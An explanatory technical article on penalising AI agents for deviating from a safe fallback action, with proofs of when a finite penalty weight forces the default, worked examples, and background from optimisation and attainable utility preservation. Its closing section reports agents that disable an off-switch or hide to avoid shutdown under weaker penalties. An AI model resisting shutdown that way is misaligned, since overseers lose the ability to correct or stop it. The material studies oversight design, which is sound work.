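# Safe fallback actions: penalising deviation from a known-safe default, and when the default is guaranteed to be chosen

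## What a safe fallback is and how a decision rule uses one

A safe fallback is an action that the designers of an automated system believe is harmless, and that the system takes when its other options look too risky. Electric trains have long had one, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. Software agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions to reach a goal, can have fallbacks too. An agent that manages someone's email can leave a message unsent, and an agent that writes code can hand a doubtful change to a programmer.

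An agent with a safe fallback also needs a rule for when to take it. One such rule gives every action the agent considers a penalty that grows with the action's distance from the fallback. A number called the penalty weight sets how much this penalty counts against the benefit the agent expects from the action. At weight zero, the agent takes whichever action it rates highest. As the weight rises, it gives up actions far from the fallback, and under conditions that need proof, a large enough weight makes it take the fallback in every situation.

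Overman and Bayati combined these pieces in this form in May 2026, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They wanted to supervise AI systems whose abilities begin to exceed those of their supervisors. Their penalty comes from a panel of weaker, trusted models. The method combines the panel's opinions into one measure of how risky an action looks and blocks the action once enough concern has accumulated.

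Both the penalty and the adjustable caution setting come from earlier work. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) penalised agents for departing from a "do nothing" action, an approach called attainable utility preservation. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) showed how to adjust a caution setting using the losses an agent accumulates over time.

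### Two standards for one action

At each step the agent is in some state s, which includes everything about the situation that is relevant to the choice. It has a list of candidate actions C(s), such as three draft replies to a customer or five moves on a grid. A policy is a rule that picks one action from the list in each state. The simplest policy computes a utility score U(s,a) for each candidate a and picks the one with the highest score.

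The score may be wrong. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot whose designers made a mistake in its reward function, the formula that defines success for the robot. If the mistake sends the robot to the wrong corner of the building, the designers lose an afternoon correcting the formula. They can correct it just as quickly if the robot breaks an expensive machine, but that won't repair the machine.

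So the designer needs a second number, the loss ℓ(s,a), which measures from 0 to 1 how bad the executed action was by the designer's own standard. For a coding agent, the loss could be 1 when the agent ships code with a security hole and 0 otherwise, while the utility score measures only how thorough the fix is. The same patch can then have both the highest utility on the list and a loss of 1.

An agent usually can't avoid bad actions just by comparing their losses, because it doesn't know the losses in advance. In one test case from Lekeufack and colleagues, a simulated robot crosses a space full of pedestrians. Its planner uses predictions of where people will walk, and it learns their real positions only after the robot has committed itself. To steer away from harm, an agent therefore needs something it can compute before it acts, such as the distance from a default that people already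 believe to be harmless.

### What can serve as the baseline

The baseline action, a0(s), is the default that the designer chooses for state s. It depends on the state because staying still is a sensible default for a parked car but a dangerous one for a car in the fast lane, where the designer would choose something like pulling over.

The simplest baseline is to do nothing. In the small grid-shaped test worlds of Turner and colleagues, the agent can move in four directions or take a "no-op", an action that has no effect of its own. Another common choice is to defer to a person. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but may first ask for a confirmation check, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A baseline can also do part of the job. For example, a coding agent might submit the smallest patch that addresses the reported bug,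 which solves fewer problems than an ambitious rewrite but leaves a reviewer less to check.

For agents that run on language models, the obvious fallback is to stop and explain why. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) added a "quit" action to the choices of 12 models and tested them on 144 tasks that combined vague instructions with risky tools such as bank accounts, health records and door locks. Language models simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the agent explicitly when it must quit raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by 0.03. Helpfulness had little room to fall, though, because nearly all of the models scored only about 1 or less on it before they were given the option to quit.

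The drawback of falling back is easier to see when the agent should finish some of the tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and should refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a failing tool. An agent that always refuses gets half of the tasks right but never both tasks in a pair. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. A fallback is therefore useful only if the agent takes it selectively, and the deviation penalty is an attempt to make that selection depend on something other than the agent's own judgement of when to stop.

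### The decision rule

An overseer is any scoring function that rates candidate actions and does not act. It might be a small language model that grades patches for suspicious code. With N overseers, let qi(s,a) be the rating that overseer i gives to action a in state s. The deviation penalty adds up, over all the overseers, the gap between the rating of the action and the rating of the baseline:

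Δ(s,a) = |q1(s,a) − q1(s,a0(s))| + … + |qN(s,a) − qN(s,a0(s))|

The agent then chooses the candidate a in C(s) that maximises

U(s,a) − λΔ(s,a)

where λ is the penalty weight. If the baseline ties with another action for the highest value, the agent takes the baseline.

An action beats the baseline only if its advantage in utility, U(s,a) − U(s,a0(s)), is larger than the weight λ times its deviation penalty. No overseer has a veto, since a big enough advantage can outweigh any finite amount of disagreement at a given λ. Turner and colleagues suggest that the weight in their own penalty can be loosely interpreted as the degree to which the designer suspects that the reward function is mistaken.

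The value of λ means little without the scales of the utility scores and the ratings. If a designer rescales the utility scores from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 10 and leaves the ratings alone, every value of λ at which the agent's choice changes becomes ten times larger. The direction of λ's scale is also a convention. Here a larger λ means more caution, while in the general theory of Lekeufack and colleagues the lowest values give the most cautious decisions.

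The vertical bars in the formula take the absolute value of each gap, so ratings above the baseline's add to the penalty just as ratings below it do. Even a patch that every overseer rates as cleaner than the default is penalised. Δ therefore measures difference from the default, and how well it tracks danger depends on the overseers and on the default itself.

### One state, worked by hand

Suppose a coding agent has a list of three patches, and four overseers rate each patch from 0 to 1, giving cleaner code higher ratings. The numbers are invented.

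| | Baseline (minimal patch) | Mild patch | Bold patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Overseer 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Overseer 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Overseer 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Deviation penalty Δ | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Utility score U | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The four gaps for the mild patch are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5. The gaps for the bold patch are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which sum to 2.0. After the penalty, the baseline still scores 0.3 for any weight λ, the mild patch scores 0.6 − 0.5λ, and the bold patch scores 1.0 − 2.0λ.

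The bold patch scores higher than the mild one when 1.0 − 2.0λ > 0.6 − 0.5λ, which simplifies to λ < 4/15, or about 0.27. Above that weight, the mild patch leads until λ = 0.6, where its score falls to 0.3 and ties with the baseline. Ties go to the baseline, so it wins at λ = 0.6 and at every larger weight.

| Penalty weight λ | Baseline | Mild patch | Bold patch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | bold |
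| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | bold |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 | mild |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | baseline |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | baseline |

This calculation does not include the loss. If the bold patch hides a security hole and the mild one is sound, a weight of 0.4 is ideal because the agent avoids the harm and still delivers more than the minimum. A weight of 1.0 would also avoid the harm, but the agent would reject the mild patch. If the mild patch has the hole instead, and the overseers, who rated it close to the baseline, have mostly missed the hole, a weight of 0.4 makes the agent choose the harmful patch. A weight of 0.6 or more avoids the hole, and so does a weight below about 0.27, at which the agent takes the bold patch.

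### Zero penalty, zero loss, and being chosen

The statement that an agent "falls back on a safe default" combines three claims that need quite different support, so it doesn't describe a single property of the decision rule.

The baseline has zero penalty by definition, because substituting a0(s) for a in the formula for Δ makes each term a rating minus itself. Turner and colleagues likewise compared acting with not acting at each time step, partly so that not acting would incur no penalty. Any baseline has zero penalty, even a disastrous one. If the designer of the coding agent had named the bold patch as the default, its penalty would have been zero.

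Zero loss for the baseline is an assumption about the world. It requires ℓ(s,a0(s)) = 0 in every state, and no calculation with ratings and weights can establish that. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge in their own setting that, for decisions in general, nothing guarantees a safe option exists, and that finding one takes knowledge of the particular domain. They contrast this with prediction, where a forecaster who must name a set of possible outcomes can always name all of them and never be wrong.

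Waymo's confirmation requests show how the assumption can fail. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out its traffic lights. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog built up, and in some cases the delayed answers added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reported that cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and quoted a local newspaper's observation that they were blocking intersections. The harm came from many cars asking at once, since one car waiting a few seconds for an answer does almost none. A designer thinking about one car at one junction could easily leave out the state of the rest of the city. Waymo had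 adopted the requests out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

A default can also stop being harmless because of what the agent has already done. Liu and colleagues describe a travel agent program told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. In their tests, models cancelled the flight first, found no suitable seat, and only then stopped to report the problem, which left the user with no booking. Stopping to ask the user before cancelling would have done almost no harm, even if the message had been the same.

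When the zero-loss assumption is false, a higher penalty weight can cause harm because it makes the agent choose the default more often. If the default is the harmful action in that state, the highest penalty weight causes the most harm, even though it is the most conservative setting.

Including a fallback among an agent's options does not guarantee that the agent will choose it. Guaranteeing that requires a proof about the decision rule. In the experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues, the strictest instructions told every model that it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences. Claude 4 Sonnet quit in 72% of the tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model, never quit.

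The penalised rule relies on a calculation instead of that kind of compliance. In the worked state, any weight of 0.6 or more is enough for the agent to choose the baseline. Other states may need a larger weight, because a candidate may have a larger advantage in utility or a smaller deviation penalty. If all the overseers rate a candidate exactly as they rate the baseline, its penalty is zero, and the agent will prefer it at every weight if its utility score is even slightly higher. A guarantee for all states requires excluding such candidates and then finding one finite weight that is large enough in every state.

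## When a finite penalty weight makes the baseline the choice in every state

For agents with finitely many states and actions, Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives a formula for a finite penalty weight that makes the agent choose the baseline in every state. Their lemma requires every candidate except the baseline to have a positive deviation penalty. Agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, or whose baseline is a set of probabilities instead of a single action, need a separate analysis. For some common penalties, no finite weight makes these agents match the baseline exactly.

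### The lemma and its proof

Let g(s,a) = U(s,a) − U(s,a0(s)) be the utility gain of candidate a, which is how far it outscores the baseline before any penalty. In each state, compute the ratio of gain to penalty for every candidate other than the baseline. Take the largest ratio, or zero if none of them is positive:

λ*(s) = max{0, max g(s,a)/Δ(s,a)}

The inner maximum is over the candidates other than a0(s). The baseline threshold λ̄ is the largest value of λ*(s) in any state. According to the lemma, λ̄ is finite, and the agent selects the baseline in every state whenever λ ≥ λ̄.

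The proof compares the baseline with one rival at a time. The baseline has no penalty, so it scores U(s,a0(s)) whatever the weight is, while a rival a scores U(s,a) − λΔ(s,a). The baseline does at least as well as the rival when

U(s,a0(s)) ≥ U(s,a) − λΔ(s,a)

Since Δ(s,a) is positive, we can rearrange and divide by it, which gives

λ ≥ g(s,a)/Δ(s,a)

If the weight is at least λ*(s), this inequality holds for every rival in state s. No rival then scores higher than the baseline, and ties go to the baseline, so the agent chooses it. The threshold λ*(s) is finite because it is the largest of finitely many ratios, and λ̄ is finite because it is the largest λ*(s) over finitely many states. Any weight of at least λ̄ is also at least λ*(s) in every state, so the agent chooses the baseline in every state.

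λ̄ is the smallest penalty weight that makes the baseline the choice in every state. If λ is at least zero but below λ̄, some state has a candidate whose ratio exceeds λ, and in that state the candidate scores higher than the baseline.

This argument doesn't use the loss, so the lemma holds whether the default is harmless or disastrous. It is a separate assumption that the default does no harm.

### The worked state and a rare one

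In the coding agent's state from the earlier example, the mild patch has a utility gain of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.5, so its ratio is 0.6. The bold patch has a gain of 0.7 and a penalty of 2.0, so its ratio is 0.35. The threshold for this state is the larger ratio, 0.6, which matches the table of scores.

The mild patch sets the threshold, even though the bold one offers more than twice the gain. The bold patch falls behind the baseline at a weight of 0.35 because the overseers rate it so differently from the baseline. Candidates that look almost like the default are the hardest to rule out by raising the weight.

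Now suppose there is one more state, which the agent rarely reaches. In this state, one candidate, perhaps a small edit to a configuration file, has a gain of 0.5. The four overseers rate it so close to the baseline that its penalty is only 0.1. The ratio of gain to penalty is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so λ̄ rises from 0.6 to 5.

At a weight of 2, the agent takes the baseline in the common state but not in the rare one, where the edit still leads by 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. At a weight of 5, that lead falls to zero. The formula for λ̄ contains no probabilities, so λ̄ doesn't depend on how often the rare state occurs, and the guarantee covers every state, including any that an adversary might steer the agent into.

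A weight of 5 also makes the agent reject sound patches in other states. Suppose that in a third state a sound patch has a gain of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.4. The agent would choose it at any weight below 2, but at 5 it rejects the patch and every other candidate whose ratio of gain to penalty is 5 or less. A designer who only wants to exclude harmful candidates may be able to use a smaller weight, since it doesn't have to exclude harmless candidates with high ratios.

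The threshold is also very sensitive to small penalties. If the overseers' ratings of the configuration edit had differed from the baseline's by 0.01 in total instead of 0.1, λ̄ would have been 50. Overman and Bayati use an example with one state and two actions to show that the threshold can be any positive number. If the risky action has a gain of G and a penalty of 1, the threshold is G. So no weight fixed in advance is high enough for every task. To calculate the threshold for a given task, a designer would need the scores and ratings of every candidate in every state, which is rarely practical.

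### The exact condition

The lemma's assumptions are sufficient, but they are stricter than they need to be. As long as the baseline is on the candidate list in every state, a weight λ ≥ 0 makes the agent take it everywhere if and only if

g(s,a) ≤ λΔ(s,a) for every state s and every candidate a in C(s)

This follows from the decision rule. The inequality holds exactly when a's score after the penalty is no higher than the baseline's. If it holds for all candidates, the baseline has the highest score or ties for it, and the agent chooses the baseline because ties go to it. If it fails for even one candidate, that candidate scores higher than the baseline, and the agent chooses another action in that state. A finite weight therefore makes the baseline the choice in every state exactly when a single λ satisfies all of these inequalities. Every larger λ then satisfies them too, because penalties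 are never negative.

The condition has two parts. A candidate with zero penalty must have no utility gain, since the right-hand side is zero for it at every weight. For the remaining candidates, the ratios g(s,a)/Δ(s,a) must have a common upper bound. The smallest such bound, or zero if that bound is negative, is the baseline threshold. With finitely many states and candidates, the smallest bound is the largest ratio, as in the lemma.

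A finite weight can still be enough in some cases that the lemma excludes. A candidate can have zero penalty if its utility score is no higher than the baseline's. The number of states can be infinite if, for example, no gain is larger than 1 and no positive penalty is smaller than 0.1, because no ratio can then exceed 10. Penalties can also shrink towards zero if the gains shrink at least as fast. For example, if the gain in state n is 1/n² and the penalty is 1/n, the ratio is 1/n, so a weight of 1 is enough for all the states.

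### Where the condition fails

The simplest failure occurs when a candidate has a positive gain and no penalty. This can easily happen when the overseers give whole-number scores from 1 to 10, or when the candidate differs from the baseline only in code that none of them has read.

A designer can fix this by adding a small constant, say 0.01, to the penalty for every action except the baseline. If utility scores run from 0 to 1, no gain is larger than 1, so a weight of 100 is always enough. This restores the guarantee but doesn't make the overseers better at spotting harm, and at a weight of 100 the agent also gives up nearly everything else.

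With infinitely many states, each state can have a finite threshold even though no finite weight makes the agent choose the baseline in all of them. Suppose each state offers one candidate with a gain of 1, and the penalties in successive states are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The thresholds are then 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whatever weight the designer picks, the agent still departs from the baseline in every state whose number is higher than that weight.

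The same thing can happen inside a single state that has infinitely many candidates. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018), a paper on constrained optimisation, gives an example in which, in the present terms, candidate n has a gain of 1/n and a penalty of 1/n². The ratio of gain to penalty is n, so it grows without limit. At a weight of 10, the agent's best choice is candidate 20, which beats the baseline by 0.025. At a weight of 100, it is candidate 200, which beats the baseline by 0.0025. As the weight increases, the agent chooses candidates closer to the baseline but never the baseline itself.

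Dolgopolik also restates a general fact that makes such failures less severe. If a best choice exists at every large enough weight, the penalty of that choice tends to zero as the weight grows. In the example, candidate 200 has a penalty of only 0.000025. How much this helps depends on whether the loss shrinks along with the penalty, and it may not if the overseers have missed a security hole.

Real software has finitely many states, so a largest ratio of utility gain to penalty exists, but that fact gives no idea of its size. The number of states can be enormous. An agent that reads up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 symbols has more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Rounding the ratings gives a usable bound. If every rating is a multiple of 0.1, then no positive penalty can be smaller than 0.1, and with utility scores between 0 and 1 no ratio can exceed 10, however many states there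 are. But rounding also turns small penalties into zeros, and if even one candidate with higher utility than the baseline has zero penalty, no weight makes the baseline the choice in every state.

Unbounded utility causes the same problem. If every penalty is 1 and the gains in successive states are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the thresholds again rise without limit. This could happen if the utility score were an amount of money and the agent kept being offered bigger deals. Capping the score removes the problem. A finite agent can have a similar problem, because in most programming languages a calculation can overflow to a special value for infinity, which stays infinite when any finite penalty is subtracted.

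Finally, the guarantee fails if the baseline is missing from the list of candidates, because the agent then can't select it however badly the others score. Overman and Bayati therefore require the baseline to be among the candidates in every state. If the minimal patch is removed from the list in the worked example, the agent chooses the mild patch at every weight above about 0.27, even at 5,000. It does so even though all the inequalities hold from 0.6 upwards. If the mild patch has a security hole, raising the weight won't avoid it. The baseline could easily be missing when an agent's language model writes the list, so the surrounding program should add the baseline itself instead of relying on the model to propose it.

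### What the tie-break does

At a weight of exactly λ̄, the candidate with the largest ratio scores the same as the baseline, as the mild patch did at 0.6. Without a rule for ties, the agent could choose either, and the lemma would hold only for weights strictly above λ̄.

If every rival has a positive penalty, the tie-break rule makes little difference, because any increase in the weight, however small, breaks the tie in the baseline's favour. The rule matters more when a rival has zero gain and zero penalty. Such a rival has the same score as the baseline at every weight, so only the tie-break makes the agent choose the baseline. That choice matters if the overseers have missed some harm in the other action.

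Dolgopolik finds the same distinction in optimisation. At the threshold weight, every solution of the original constrained problem also solves the penalised one, but the penalised problem may have other solutions too. In general, only a weight above the threshold rules these out. On a computer, setting the weight slightly above λ̄ is safer than setting it equal to λ̄, because rounding errors can break a tie either way.

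### When the action is a number

Many agents choose an amount instead of an item from a list. Suppose the action is a number a between −1 and 1, such as how far to turn a valve, and the baseline is a = 0, which leaves the valve alone. Let the utility score be U = a, so that with no penalty the agent would turn the valve all the way to a = 1.

Try the squared distance first, Δ = a². The agent maximises a − λa², whose slope is 1 − 2λa. The slope is zero at

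a = 1/(2λ)

and this is the agent's choice for any weight of at least 0.5. (At lower weights the formula gives a number above 1, and the agent simply takes a = 1.) A weight of 10 gives 0.05 and a weight of 100 gives 0.005. The choice is never zero.

With the plain distance, Δ = |a|, the agent maximises a − λ|a|. For positive a this equals (1 − λ)a, which rises with a if λ < 1 and falls if λ > 1. A negative a lowers utility and adds a penalty. The agent therefore turns the valve all the way if λ < 1 and leaves it alone if λ > 1. If λ = 1, all values from 0 to 1 are tied, and the tie-break selects zero.

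The difference follows from the exact condition. Under the squared penalty, the ratio of gain to penalty is a/a² = 1/a, which grows without bound as a approaches zero from above. Under the plain distance, the ratio is a/|a|, which never exceeds 1. The squared penalty fails because of actions very close to the baseline, where halving the action halves the gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter.

If the valve moves only in steps of 0.01, the smallest positive action is 0.01, so the largest ratio is 1/0.01 = 100, and a weight of 100 restores the baseline even with the squared penalty. The lemma holds here because the list of actions is finite. But halving the step size raises the required weight to 200, and the weight keeps growing as the steps get smaller.

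Whether this matters in practice depends on the loss. If the harm from turning the valve is proportional to a, a setting of 0.005 causes almost no harm, and the squared penalty is good enough. But if the slightest turn breaks a sterile seal, the loss is 1 at every finite weight.

### Exact and smooth penalties in optimisation

This problem arose decades ago in constrained optimisation, which seeks the best value of some quantity among the points that satisfy a set of constraints. One method is to drop the constraints and subtract a penalty from the quantity, equal to a weight times the amount by which a point violates them. The penalty is called exact if some finite weight gives the same solutions as the constraints. Here the constraint is "take the baseline", and Δ measures the violation.

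Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, credits the idea to Eremin (1966) and Zangwill (1967), and describes it as extending the older "big-M" method for linear problems. Zangwill's paper, *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions*, replaced the constrained problem with a sequence of unconstrained ones. For concave problems, which have no separate local peaks where a search could get stuck, he needed only one unconstrained problem, or at most finitely many.

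An engineer uses a penalty method to make the constraint hold in the final answer. The designer of an agent with a fallback doesn't need a penalty for that, because deleting the other candidates would make the agent take the baseline every time. Exactness is useful to the designer because it lets one adjustable number cover the whole range from no caution to complete fallback.

Dolgopolik's general result is the exact condition above, expressed in the language of optimisation: a penalty is exact if and only if the ratio of improvement to penalty has a finite least upper bound, which is then the smallest weight that works. But he measures improvement relative to the best point with zero penalty, and there may be several zero-penalty points. An agent with an exact penalty in his sense therefore chooses the best zero-penalty action, which is the baseline only if no other zero-penalty action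 has a higher utility score.

Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, studied penalties that are a function Q of the size of the violation, and required Q to rise from zero with a positive slope. The plain distance has slope 1 at zero. The square has slope 0, and they note that it is well known that no finite weight is enough for it, with an exception for linear problems. Adding the plain distance to the square makes a finite weight sufficient.

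In the valve example, using the sum Δ = |a| + a² as the penalty means that the agent maximises (1 − λ)a − λa² over a ≥ 0. The best choice of a is the smaller of (1 − λ)/(2λ) and 1 when λ < 1, and zero when λ ≥ 1.

| Penalty weight λ | Choice with a² | Choice with \|a\| | Choice with \|a\| + a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
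| 100 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain distance, the agent jumps from one extreme to the other at λ = 1. With the sum, it moves gradually towards the baseline as λ increases and reaches it also at λ = 1, which seems better for a control that someone will adjust in small steps.

The graph of |a| has a sharp corner, or kink, at zero, which smooth penalties lack. Dolgopolik explains why smooth penalties generally fail. A penalty is never negative and equals zero at the baseline, so the baseline is its lowest point, and a smooth curve is flat at its lowest point. If the utility score has any upward slope there, a small enough move gains more utility than it adds in penalty, whatever the weight. The exception is a utility score that is also flat at the baseline. With U = a² and Δ = a², for example, the agent returns to zero once λ reaches 1.

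For kinked penalties, a result by Frank Clarke that Burke reproduces gives an easily calculated weight. Suppose the utility score never changes by more than L per unit of distance between two actions, and let the penalty be the distance from the baseline. Any action's gain over the baseline is then at most L times its penalty, so a weight of L is enough (for the valve, L is 1). If the same L holds in every state, so does the guarantee, even with infinitely many states and a continuous range of actions.

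The deviation penalty of Overman and Bayati adds up absolute differences between ratings, but it can still be a smooth function of the action, which is what the agent varies. Suppose a single overseer rates the valve setting by 1 − a², which is highest when the agent leaves the valve alone (a = 0) and falls off smoothly on both sides. The gap between the ratings is |(1 − a²) − 1| = a², which is the squared penalty again, so no finite weight makes the agent leave the valve alone. For a finite weight to work, at least one overseer's rating has to change at a steady rate as the action moves away from the baseline, so a rating that peaks smoothly there doesn't help.

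Optimisation theory has a standard safeguard against this. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) considers the usual kinked penalty, the sum of the absolute violations, which is exact if the best solutions satisfy the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification and the penalised cost grows without limit in every direction. Among other things, the qualification rules out writing the constraint "a = 0" as "a² = 0". Both describe the same point, but the violation of "a² = 0" is flat there.

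Smooth penalties still have an advantage, because many algorithms improve a solution by following slopes, and Burke notes that kinks can prevent them from converging quickly. This isn't a problem for an agent that compares three patches, but it may be for one that adjusts millions of numbers in a neural network. *Smooth exact penalty functions II* (2018) analyses a specially built smooth penalty and proves that it is exact if and only if the standard kinked penalty is. In the basic version of this smooth penalty, the required weight grows like the square of the weight for the kinked penalty.

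Another option is to keep the constraint and use the smooth penalty only as an aid. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, with a limit on the total cost it may incur. They report that pure penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large weights, and otherwise produce agents that are too cautious or that keep breaking the limit. Their method keeps the limit and enforces it exactly with a multiplier that rises as long as the violation lasts. It also adds a squared penalty when the agent exceeds the limit, which speeds up the return to safety. They prove that this penalty leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged, as judged by the standard first-order conditions for an optimum.

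### When the baseline is a set of probabilities

The default can be a reference policy π0 instead of a single action. π0 gives each action a probability, such as 99% for sending the standard reply and 1% for sending a personal one. The agent then chooses its own probabilities, π, and the penalty measures how far π is from π0. The utility score of π is the average of U over the actions, weighted by their probabilities under π.

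A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under the agent's own probabilities, of the logarithm of π(a)/π0(a):

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π0(a))

It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. With this penalty, the agent's best choice is

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(U(a)/λ)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into KL(π‖π*) and rearrange. The result is that the average utility minus λKL(π‖π0) equals λ ln Z − λKL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π*.

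The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the action's utility score. The result matches the reference exactly only if this factor is the same for every action the reference ever takes, which requires those actions to have the same utility score. If their scores differ, the factors approach 1 as λ grows but never all become equal, so no finite weight is enough.

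Suppose the reference takes a cautious action with probability 0.99 and a risky one with probability 0.01, and that their utility scores are 0 and 1. The odds of the risky action are 1 to 99 under the reference, and the KL penalty multiplies them by exp(1/λ). The probability of the risky action is therefore

0.01 exp(1/λ)/(0.99 + 0.01 exp(1/λ))

The total-variation distance behaves differently. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which equals the amount of probability the agent has moved. Moving an amount x from the cautious action to the risky one raises the average utility by x and adds a penalty of λx. The agent therefore takes the risky action every time if λ is below 1, and moves no probability if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 all the options are tied, and the agent chooses the reference if ties are broken in its favour.

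| Penalty weight λ | Probability of the risky action, KL | Probability of the risky action, total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9955 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5999 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0695 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0267 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0110 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.01 |

With more than two actions, the total-variation penalty still has a finite threshold if the utility scores are bounded. Moving a unit of probability gains at most the difference between the highest and lowest utility scores, so a weight equal to that difference is always enough.

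Near the reference, moving a small probability x to the risky action adds about 50x² to the KL divergence but x to the total variation. As with a² and |a| earlier, the KL penalty is flat at the reference, while the total-variation penalty has a kink there.

One advantage of the KL penalty over total variation is that if the reference gives an action a probability of zero, π*(a) is also zero at every positive weight. Under total variation, an agent with a low weight can put all its probability on such an action. The same property makes the KL penalty useless when the baseline is a single action, because the agent then takes that action at every positive weight.

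If the risky action has a loss of 1, an agent that returns exactly to the reference policy still has an average loss of 0.01, and no weight under either penalty brings the loss below that. In a million decisions, the reference policy would take about 10,000 harmful actions, and an agent under the KL penalty with a weight of 10 would take about 11,040. A user who can accept an average loss of 0.02 doesn't need the agent to match the reference exactly, because the KL penalty achieves that loss at a weight of about 1.42.

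## How deviation is measured, and how that sets the weight needed

The penalty weight an agent needs depends on how deviation is measured. A weight of 2 can stop an agent from acting under one measure and barely restrain it under another. The sum of rating gaps in the decision rule derives from a measure that Turner and colleagues designed to limit the side effects of agents whose goals contain mistakes.

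### Attainable utility preservation

Side effects tend to hinder many goals at once. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that needs the machine. An action that changes how well a robot can achieve many unrelated goals has probably changed how well it can achieve the right one too. The robot can therefore avoid such actions even if its designers gave it the wrong goal and can't yet say what the right one is.

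Attainable utility preservation turns this idea into a formula. The designer supplies N auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qi(s,a) be the largest total reward that the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then devoted itself to that goal, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Researchers call this number a Q-value. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

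Penalty(s,a) = |Q1(s,a) − Q1(s,∅)| + … + |QN(s,a) − QN(s,∅)|

The agent doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals. It pursues its task reward R(s,a) minus a share of the penalty:

R(s,a) − λ Penalty(s,a)/Scale(s)

In the experiments, the scaling term Scale(s) was Q1(s,∅) + … + QN(s,∅), the total the agent could still achieve on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Without a scaling term, counting auxiliary rewards in cents instead of dollars would make the penalty a hundred times larger.

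Suppose a robot's Q-values on three auxiliary goals are 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. The scaling term is their sum, 20. If the robot pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it out again, the Q-values become 10, 1 and 3. The penalty is 0 + 5 + 1 = 6, or 0.3 after scaling. At a weight of 0.67, the default weight in the experiments, the push reduces the robot's reward by about 0.2.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, one of which had a crate like this. An ordinary agent took the direct route to its goal and wedged the crate in the corner, while the penalised agent reached the goal without doing so. Each auxiliary goal assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state. The standard setting was 30 such goals, but five were enough, which supports the idea that an agent's prospects on different goals tend to rise and fall together. In a follow-up paper, *Avoiding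 Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), a single random goal was enough for agents in larger worlds to complete their tasks and avoid many side effects.

The scaling term also creates a threshold at λ = 1. In most of the grid worlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. After that the agent can achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal, so all the Q-values fall to zero and the penalty equals the scaling term. The scaled penalty is therefore exactly 1 whatever the auxiliary goals are, and the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default weight. Agents with a weight above 1 never finished. The threshold is again the ratio of gain to penalty, here 1 to 1, and the scaling term makes it the same in all of these worlds.

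### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues penalised an agent for becoming better at an auxiliary goal, as well as for becoming worse, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If a robot predicts that its designers will switch it off unless it acts, hiding in the factory improves its prospects on almost every goal compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would therefore not discourage hiding.

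In one grid-world test of this, the agent could disable an off-switch. It left the switch alone under the full method, but disabled it under a variant that penalised only losses. It also disabled the switch under relative reachability, an older method that penalises an agent for losing the ability to reach states.

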